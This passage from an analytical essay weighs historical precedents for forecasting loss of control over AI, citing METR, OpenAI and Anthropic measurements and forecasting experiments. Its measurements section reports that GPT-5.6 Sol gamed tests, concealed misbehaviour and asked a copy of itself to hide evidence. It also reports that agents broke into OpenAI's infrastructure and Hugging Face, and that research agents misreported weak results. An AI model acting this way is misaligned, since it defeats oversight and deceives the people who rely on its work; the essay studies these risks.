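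They judged smallpox only somewhat analogous to AGI. They thought the financial crisis was analogous enough to give "some small reason" for concern, because influential people had been overconfident and had ignored unlikely disasters, and nobody had been responsible for some of the risks. They concluded that the response to climate change probably offers limited insight, because its expected damage is much smaller and falls mostly on poor countries, so policy-makers have less to lose personally. They excluded *geomagnetic storms*, solar disturbances that can damage satellites and power grids, because their effects are far too small. They looked only briefly at cyberwarfare, ozone-depleting chemicals and the Cuban missile crisis, and called for more work before drawing conclusions from them.

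This list barely overlaps with the five features discussed above. It doesn't mention agency, replicability or a capability gap, and only the unpredictable timing has much to do with speed. The lists differ because MIRI was predicting whether governments would prepare in time, which depends on their incentives and experience. A bank collapse can test those just as well as an AI escape can, but it provides no evidence about whether an AI would evade attempts to shut it down.

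A forecast of losing control may need both kinds of precedent. Suppose AI systems have a 40 percent chance of escaping control if governments fail to act well, and governments have a 50 percent chance of failing. If good policy would remove the danger, the risk of losing control is 20 percent. Conquests and computer worms might help estimate the first number, and the financial crisis might help estimate the second. People who disagree over whether AI is more like Cortés or a banking crisis may be estimating different parts of the same calculation.

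### The size of the disaster

MIRI's study relied heavily on the sixth feature to choose among precedents, and this feature is the hardest to defend. MIRI found estimates of expected losses from geomagnetic storms ranging from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the highest estimate comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. MIRI therefore excluded storms. It also gave little weight to climate change, because the expected damage from climate change was very small compared with that from AI.

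Expected damage is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability, so applying this criterion requires an estimate of how likely an AI disaster is. Suppose such a disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, another invented number. At a probability of 10 percent, the expected damage is $100 trillion, and storms are far too small to compare. At 0.1 percent, it is $1 trillion, which is less than the top estimate for storms. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe would therefore accept precedents that someone more worried would reject. If they then use those precedents to estimate the risk, their estimates will partly reflect what they already assumed about it.

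The comparison also mixes two kinds of loss. The $13 trillion is what the crisis cost after policy-makers failed to prevent it. If they had prevented it, the case might have looked too small to include. A criterion based on actual damage tends to exclude cases that policy-makers handled well, which biases the class toward failure. MIRI mentioned that the response to ozone depletion may have been surprisingly swift. If so, selecting cases by actual damage might have excluded ozone depletion.

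The size of a threat could still be causally relevant, because governments presumably try harder when more is at stake. But they respond to the danger they perceive, as Sinick's own explanation of the crisis suggests. He thought that people would act to save themselves if they believed AI risk was large, and leave it to somebody else if they believed it was small. A forecaster could compare how large officials thought each threat was at the time, without knowing how large the AI risk really is.

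Readers of the study proposed other features. In a comment on MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, one reader called nuclear weapons the best case by far, because they came from a new scientific insight, offered great benefits as well as dangers, gave a large advantage to whoever was first and could be developed in secret. Another reader made the financial crisis look more relevant by pointing out that people were making money right up to it and did not want the boom to end, which might also be true of AI.

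### Recent uses of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons had only two of the five features, but they remain one of the most common precedents for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies are transformative, have peaceful and harmful uses, come from scientific breakthroughs and matter to national strategy. They often add that nuclear weapons are the most relevant precedent for harm on a global scale, which is close to MIRI's size criterion. They mention the five features mainly when acknowledging differences. They note that AI is software, is hard to monitor, is progressing much faster and is developed mainly by private companies, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about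 its danger.

Hatz argues that these differences matter less than critics think, because many uses of the comparison don't require close similarity. One use is to borrow concepts. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which discouraged both from attacking. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI, suggesting that rivals could threaten to sabotage one another's important AI facilities to deter attempts at dominance. Another use is to make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish, such as handing control of dangerous AI activities to an international body, which governments seriously discussed doing with nuclear activities after 1945.

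Hatz is right about these two uses, since a borrowed concept or proposal can be worth considering even if the nuclear case can't be used to predict anything about AI. Her third use, warnings about what won't work, is different because a warning is a prediction. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because their ideas would leak at a similar rate and rivals would be close behind. His conclusion depends on secrets escaping from AI companies about as easily as they escaped from Los Alamos, not on AI resembling a bomb.

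The same is true of proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many who discuss the idea doubt that it would work, because inspectors can track physical material much more easily than software. Some propose monitoring advanced chips instead, which are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. But Girish Sastry and colleagues point out that chips, unlike uranium, aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a model's weights. Like Steel's comparison of rats and people, this analysis identifies the stage at which the two cases work alike and the stages at which they don't, which is much more useful than deciding whether AI is like a nuclear weapon overall.

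Authors draw different lessons from the same events. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep research on fission secret and found that their success was limited or ambiguous. Ord emphasized how badly secrecy failed, while Zaidi and Dafoe warned that it can also damage deliberation and trust. They also noted that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can see what would have happened with more secrecy or less. The word "nuclear" also covers many precedents. Earlier works tended to focus on the 1940s, when scientists were trying to control a weapon that did not yet exist, while more recent ones often focus on later treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can study it.

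## Measurements: how far AI systems have these features

The best precedent for AI depends on how far AI has each of the five features, and researchers can now check this for some of them. They have measured how long a task AI systems can finish, how persuasive the systems are compared with experts, and how often a person has to step in. Much of the evidence comes from two developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Both have a stake in the results and publish only part of their data, so their own figures deserve more caution than results from outside tests.

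### Agency: the length of task a system can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI *agent*, a model with tools that let it act on a computer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

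To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a value chosen for illustration, a system with a 16-hour horizon would complete half of the 16-hour tasks and 80 percent of the 4-hour tasks.

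Horizons have grown quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's 95 percent interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones it had. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, has a measured horizon of at least 16 hours.

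Cheating causes even more uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

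How to score cheating depends on which feature one wants to measure. Counting it as failure makes sense in a test of programming skill, because the model didn't do the programming. But agency includes trying another route when the obvious one fails, as a model does when it looks for a loophole. The time horizon is therefore an imperfect measure of agency. METR itself explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a system can act on its own.

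*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how well agents stick to a goal. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments, and chose its own steps throughout. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, and each stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent. Cortés was far more persistent and spent two years revising his plans.

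In everyday work, agents also manage shorter tasks than METR's tests suggest. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of 4 hours.

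Some of the difference arises because METR times professionals who start without knowing the project. A task that takes them an hour might take an experienced employee much less. Naam reports an estimate that this creates a gap of up to tenfold, but he finds that the horizons implied by benchmark scores differ from those at OpenAI and Google by factors of 33 and 41. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, two features that real work often lacks.

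Present systems are closer in agency to a commander than to a steam engine or a computer worm, at least over a few hours or days. This favors conquests as a precedent, but only weakly, because people still set their goals. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehavior, but was overt enough for OpenAI to notice. METR found this detection reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also have caught something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power.

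### Capability gap: ahead of debaters, behind researchers

Persuasion is one of the abilities most likely to decide a struggle for control, since Cortés won with other people's soldiers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, using 18,978 text conversations. The team was mostly from the University of Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI arguing for it, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

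All the debaters in the study had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, the AI shifted opinion more than they did. Some of them later practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but this narrowed the gap only slightly.

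| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

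In the persuasion study in the last row of the table, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI began replying almost instantly and wrote 294 words. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers removed those advantages. The capability gap in persuasion may therefore consist largely of speed and volume, in which case a forecaster who uses this study to score AI "yes" on both capability and speed is counting one advantage twice.

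The study is also limited as evidence about control. The conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes, and each participant heard only one side, whereas in a real struggle someone would be arguing against the AI. Moving a person's opinion by a few points is also much easier than getting them to obey or to risk their life, as Cortés's allies did.

The ability to break into computers could matter too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. So agents can sometimes get past the defenses of a leading AI company, but we can't tell from one incident how often they try and fail.

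The results are different in research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested good ideas on tiny or artificial data sets and then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Other AI systems reviewed the work at the agents' request and identified many of the same problems, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better when the team gave it one of the two questions.

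Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have also released stronger models since. But another test supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared people and agents by what they spend to get the same result. The task, taken from a public contest, was to make a small language model train faster. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1 percent gain. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each, and the two best achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated that agents were the cheaper choice only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, and that people did better with larger budgets.

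This uneven gap looks most like industrialization, in which machines outdid people at some tasks and were useless at others. But a newcomer only needs to be better at whatever decides the outcome, and the tests can't show which ability that is. Present systems already have part of the advantage that made the conquests possible if the deciding ability is persuasion, but not if it is long-range planning.

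### Replicability: many copies on borrowed computers

AI models easily pass the invented cutoffs for replicability, since anyone with a model's weights can run it many times. When METR tests a model, it runs every task six separate times, about a thousand runs in total, and in theory all of them could finish in about a day.

OpenAI reports that by mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. These figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language summary of OpenAI's November report. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top tenth by usage used about $23,000 or more.

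Copies of an AI can also work together, which copies of a simple worm can't. METR reports that, in incidents OpenAI disclosed to it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation of how those agents reasoned and collaborated. Cooperation makes many copies more like an army than a malware outbreak. It may also make them easier to catch, because people can monitor the messages between them.

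All these copies ran on computers that people had provided. To spread by itself, a system would have to obtain its own weights, find other machines to run on and keep them running without being noticed. The number of agents a researcher can start is not evidence either way about whether a system could do this. Replicability therefore needs separate scores for copying by people, which is clearly possible, and copying by the system itself, which remains an open question. Computer worms are the best of the five precedents for easy, exact copying, but a worm needs only a small fraction of an ordinary computer's capacity, while a leading AI model needs a lot of expensive hardware.

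Rivals may also find it harder to copy the methods behind a model than the model itself. In November 2026, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from a METR report on its research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the company's speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. The decision bears on the question Hanson and Yudkowsky left open, of how easily one developer's progress spreads to the rest, because Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't yet know everything it has learned.

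### Speed: quick actions and a disputed acceleration

AI systems already act quickly. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the persuasion study shows how large an advantage speed can be. Worms and missiles are therefore better precedents than the spread of factories for a single action, such as a break-in.

How fast AI systems improve is harder to establish. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval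 of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this increase.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If both figures are right, the pace rose by 90 percent, and AI contributed 72 percentage points of that. Without AI, Anthropic would still have been moving about 18 percent faster than before.

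There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup.

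Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

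The change appears much smaller in OpenAI's own numbers. On its internal version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, puts the industry-wide trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, but the two figures cover different models and periods.

Workers' own estimates are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) notes that its own staff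 gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated such gains.

The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it doesn't make an acceleration of the whole field likely. It also bears on k, the exponent in Yudkowsky's growth curve. According to Naam, about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. Steady progress on the index therefore means regular doublings, as when k is 1, and faster progress would suggest that k is higher. But only the part of the speedup that AI caused is relevant to k, and that part is disputed.

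Speed also depends on how quickly people can respond. METR reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. In November, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This outside judgment came almost four months after July 15, and Anthropic had finished training two more models by then.

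A developer can respond faster than an outside reviewer. When OpenAI discovered the July break-in, it shut down the computing service its training relied on and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. People may therefore have hours or days to react to a single incident, as with a computer worm. They have months to react to the overall pace of progress, which is less time than they had during industrialization but far more than they would have with a missile.

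### Dependence: help with the work and control of the machines

OpenAI's agents still need frequent help with long tasks. The company reports that over the six months before September 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In its November report, OpenAI puts the rate of success without help at 79 percent for monitoring a training run but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

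OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions were some of the researchers who handle the first stage of training, who had developed ideas with an agent. One researcher in that group thought people had better judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this would last. METR found that researchers at Anthropic also use AI mainly as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

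Even an agent that needed no help with its research would depend on people for chips, electricity and maintenance. METR saw no major shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident in this, and its forecast assumes that people keep supplying all three. These measurements provide no evidence that any present system could operate for a year without people's help. OpenAI's shutdown in July is a direct example of people withdrawing what its agents needed.

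Industrialization is the obvious precedent for machines that people must build, power and run, but it is a less reliable guide if those people are unwilling to stop helping. Cortés needed his allies, and they kept helping him until the Aztecs had lost. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 percent of their team's headcount and 30 percent of its computing power. Although the questions were hypothetical, the answers suggest that the people in a position to switch the agents off would be reluctant to do so. Measuring dependence therefore requires measuring both how much a system needs people and how reluctant those people are to withhold their help. The intervention rate covers only how much the system needs people.

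### Present values and a future target

Based on these measurements, a forecaster might score present AI "yes" on agency, replicability and speed, "no" on low dependence, and either "yes" or "no" on the capability gap. The table below shows how many of the five features each earlier precedent would share with present AI under each capability-gap score, and compares these counts with those for a future AI that has all five.

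| AI being scored | Iberian conquests | Other human species | Industrialization | Nuclear weapons | Computer worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI, with a capability gap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Present AI, without one | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Future AI with all five features | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Changing one disputed score moves the best match from the conquests and nuclear weapons to worms. For the future AI, it moves the replacement of other human species from one of the poorer matches to a tie for the best. Even perfect measurements of present systems would leave the future AI's row uncertain, because the debate about losing control is mostly about more capable systems.

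Forecasters can try to extend the trends, but small disagreements grow quickly. METR's original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If five index points make a doubling, Epoch's 14 points a year imply one every 4.3 months. The starting point is in dispute too, since the longest task on which agents succeed 80 percent of the time is about 4 hours in METR's tests and 16 minutes in Naam's estimate for OpenAI. Two years of steady growth would give these results:

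| Starting point at 80% success | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (METR's tests) | 43 hours | 194 hours |
| 16 minutes (work at OpenAI) | 3 hours | 13 hours |

The largest figure is nearly five weeks of full-time work, and the smallest is less than half a day. An AI that can work alone for five weeks might reasonably be compared to a military commander, while one that needs checking every few hours is more like a machine with an operator. Naam would doubt even the bottom row, because he finds that the time horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

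Some features have no trend to extend. For example, how much future systems rely on people will depend partly on what developers allow the systems to do, and OpenAI's pause shows that a company can change its mind within weeks.

Measurement may also become less reliable as systems improve. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A forecaster who saw less misbehavior in the test results would not know whether to lower or raise the score for agency.

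## Experiments: does judging similarity improve forecasts?

Measuring how closely a precedent matches AI on some feature does not show whether people who look for close matches forecast better. Researchers have tested this with forecasts of strikes, takeovers, film revenues and construction budgets, where they can measure the errors against known outcomes.

### How precedents come to mind

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how American environmental officials relied on the record of Milford Haven, a port in Wales, when they approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The officials thought Milford Haven was the most comparable site and considered no others. The two ports may well have been alike, but Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes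 of oil. Anyone who cites nuclear weapons as a technology that people have kept under control is also relying on an incomplete record.

Memory does not help much in finding better precedents. In experiments published in 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. About one person in ten thought of it unaided. Other participants first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads, because a large force would have set off mines. Only about three in ten of them solved the problem without a hint, but about three-quarters did when the researchers suggested using the story.

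Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus (1993) tested separately how people remember cases and how they judge them. In one of their stories, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has been shooting at her, and he promises to leave hawks alone. About a week after reading stories like this, participants read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They mostly recalled stories with similar characters, such as another bird. But when judging whether one story supported conclusions about another, they preferred stories with the same plot, such as one about a country that sells computers to a neighbor that has attacked it.

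A forecaster thinking about AI may likewise think first of other computer technologies, but agree that a conquest is a better match once someone mentions one. A procedure could help by making people look longer for precedents before they choose one.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong tested such a procedure on eight real conflicts. Each expert read a short description of a conflict, listed as many similar cases as possible, noted how each resembled and differed from the new one, and rated its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also chose, from a fixed list, the outcome that each case suggested for the new conflict. Green and Armstrong used the outcome chosen for the highest-rated case as the forecast. For example, one expert compared a hostile bid for a telephone company to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). Each case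 suggested a different outcome, so Green and Armstrong used the one for the bank takeover and predicted that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded eight responses from experts who recognized them. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
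|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' demand for 55 percent of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in new manufacturing technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Plan to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
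| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), repeats the averages for the two methods. If the procedure made no difference, each of the eight gaps would be equally likely to favor either method, and only 11 of the 256 possible combinations of directions, about 4 percent, would favor the procedure at least this much. But the athletes' demand and the water dispute account for most of the gain. Over the other six conflicts, the averages are 36 percent with the procedure and 31 percent without it.

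The unaided group also includes 44 forecasts from experts whom Green and Armstrong had asked for analogies but who couldn't think of any. In the water dispute and the telephone bid, these experts supplied every unaided forecast. The large gain in the water dispute is therefore a difference between experts who could think of a similar case and experts who couldn't.

The paper's counts allow a fairer comparison for the other six conflicts. Averaged across them, experts whom Green and Armstrong asked for analogies were right about 43 percent of the time, even counting those who had none to offer, compared with about 32 percent for experts who were never asked. The experts asked for analogies still did better, although Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random.

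### What the similarity ratings added

Green and Armstrong don't report whether analogies rated 8 had the right outcome more often than analogies rated 3, so the evidence about the ratings is indirect. It comes from four other rules they tried on the full set of 210 analogies. Counting every analogy equally gave 40 percent accuracy. The three rules that gave more weight to higher-rated analogies scored 39, 40 and 39 percent, so weighting by rating didn't improve accuracy.

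Forecasts that followed only the top-rated analogy scored 46 percent. This suggests that experts could pick out their best precedent even though their exact ratings meant little. The evidence is weak because the gap is small and the pooled rules also gave more influence to experts who listed many cases.

The number of cases seems to have mattered more. Forecasts were 38 percent accurate when the expert thought of one analogy and 56 percent when the expert thought of at least two. When experts also had direct experience of their closest analogy, accuracy reached 60 percent, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The second analogy may not have caused the improvement, since people who can list several cases may know more or try harder.

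General expertise did not have the same effect. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest, as did those who said they had a lot of experience with similar conflicts.

The 60 percent figure is a poor guide to how accurate the method could be for AI, because AI forecasters have no direct experience of precedents such as the conquest of Mexico. When experts knew their analogies only from other people's accounts, their forecasts were 37 percent accurate, compared with 49 percent when they or someone close to them had been involved. Forecasters who learn about their precedents from books should expect accuracy closer to 37 percent, which is only 5 percentage points better than the unaided experts.

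Following a fixed rule also helped. Experts who had listed and rated analogies were right 42 percent of the time when they made their own predictions. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies. Only 25 percent of those predictions were right, whereas the rule would have been right in 45 percent of the same cases. The experts evidently set aside their analogies when they disliked the answer. A forecaster who writes down a similarity criterion for AI but overrules it whenever the result seems implausible may lose most of the benefit.

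Green and Armstrong found little earlier research on the question. In a marketing study they cite, a structured way of using past sales promotions to forecast new ones was no more accurate than an expert buyer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross got a more encouraging result when they asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take. Those who recalled similar assignments were less optimistic than the others, especially if they also described how the earlier work related to the new task. This gives some support for making people explain how a precedent relates to the new case as well as name it.

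### Wider classes and closer cases

Even a conscientious expert can list only the cases that come to mind. One remedy is to collect a class of cases systematically. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested this on private-equity investment decisions in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012) and found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew.

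In their second test, Lovallo and colleagues used film revenues to compare existing methods with *similarity-based forecasting*, which keeps the whole reference class but gives more weight to the cases that people judge most similar. They proposed it as a way to use both a broad record and a forecaster's knowledge of the particular case. Film forecasters have a long list of releases with known revenues, so they can check whether weighting improves their predictions. Green and Armstrong's experts had no such list, which may be why weighting didn't help them.

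### Project budgets and the definition of "similar"

Planners of large projects have used reference classes more than anyone else. They look up how far similar projects went over budget and add an allowance, or *uplift*, to the new estimate. They might choose an uplift that would have covered the overruns on 80 percent of the past projects. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. The British *Peer review of optimism bias research report* calls for better statistical evidence that this many is enough. A list of five or ten precedents for AI is well below even that minimum.

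The amount a forecaster adds to a budget for expected overruns depends on the reference class. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, review 61 articles on the method and cite average overruns of 40 percent for rail projects and 73 percent for information technology projects. For a railway's computerized signaling system budgeted at $100 million, the forecast cost would be $140 million if it is classed as a rail project and $173 million if it is classed as an information technology project.

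A trade post, *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* (2026), describes its author's study of this problem in American mass transit. The study used a computer to group projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock, rather than by official categories such as "light rail". The grouping ignored costs and delays, so nobody could choose the features to suit the results. The new groups led to different uplifts, which shows that the definition of similarity matters, but the post doesn't say which grouping predicted better.

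Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, compared definitions of similarity by how accurate the resulting forecasts were. They interviewed 76 project managers about which properties make projects similar, then tested reference class forecasting on 52 real projects. An earlier summary, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, gives preliminary results for different numbers of properties. The table shows the average improvement over the original forecasts, in percentage points.

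| Properties that define the class | Time forecasts | Cost forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Accuracy improved up to five properties and then fell slightly, which again shows the conflict between narrowness and reliability. If every property had three levels, two properties would make 9 classes and five would make 243, far more than the 52 projects could fill. The best number of properties might therefore differ for another set of projects. A version of the method that also accounted for the variance in past errors made the forecasts worse in every case, by about 2 to 9 points, perhaps because it overcorrected.

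This is still the kind of test a similarity criterion needs. The managers proposed the features, and the finished projects showed how much those features helped. For AI, people can propose features but can't measure how much they help.

Other project studies give mixed results. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tried four reference classes for one construction project, from construction in general to the finishing of offices. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, reference class forecasting beat two standard alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough. Planners can use this finding only if they can tell beforehand how similar is enough. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference classes did best before the design stage, while statistical models did better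 once there was a detailed design.

Reference classes can also make people too cautious. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which using reference classes would have stopped some bad dams but also some worth building. Overall, it did not improve the projects' economic performance.

People also disagree about what to do when a project seems to have no precedent. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method doesn't apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. Supporters of the method warn against *uniqueness bias*, the habit of dismissing past cases because one's own project is special. Both points are reasonable, since a new reactor design can plausibly change what a plant costs, but a planner's feeling that the project is special does not. People who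 disagree about precedents for AI often make one of these two points.

### Past AI incidents and new products

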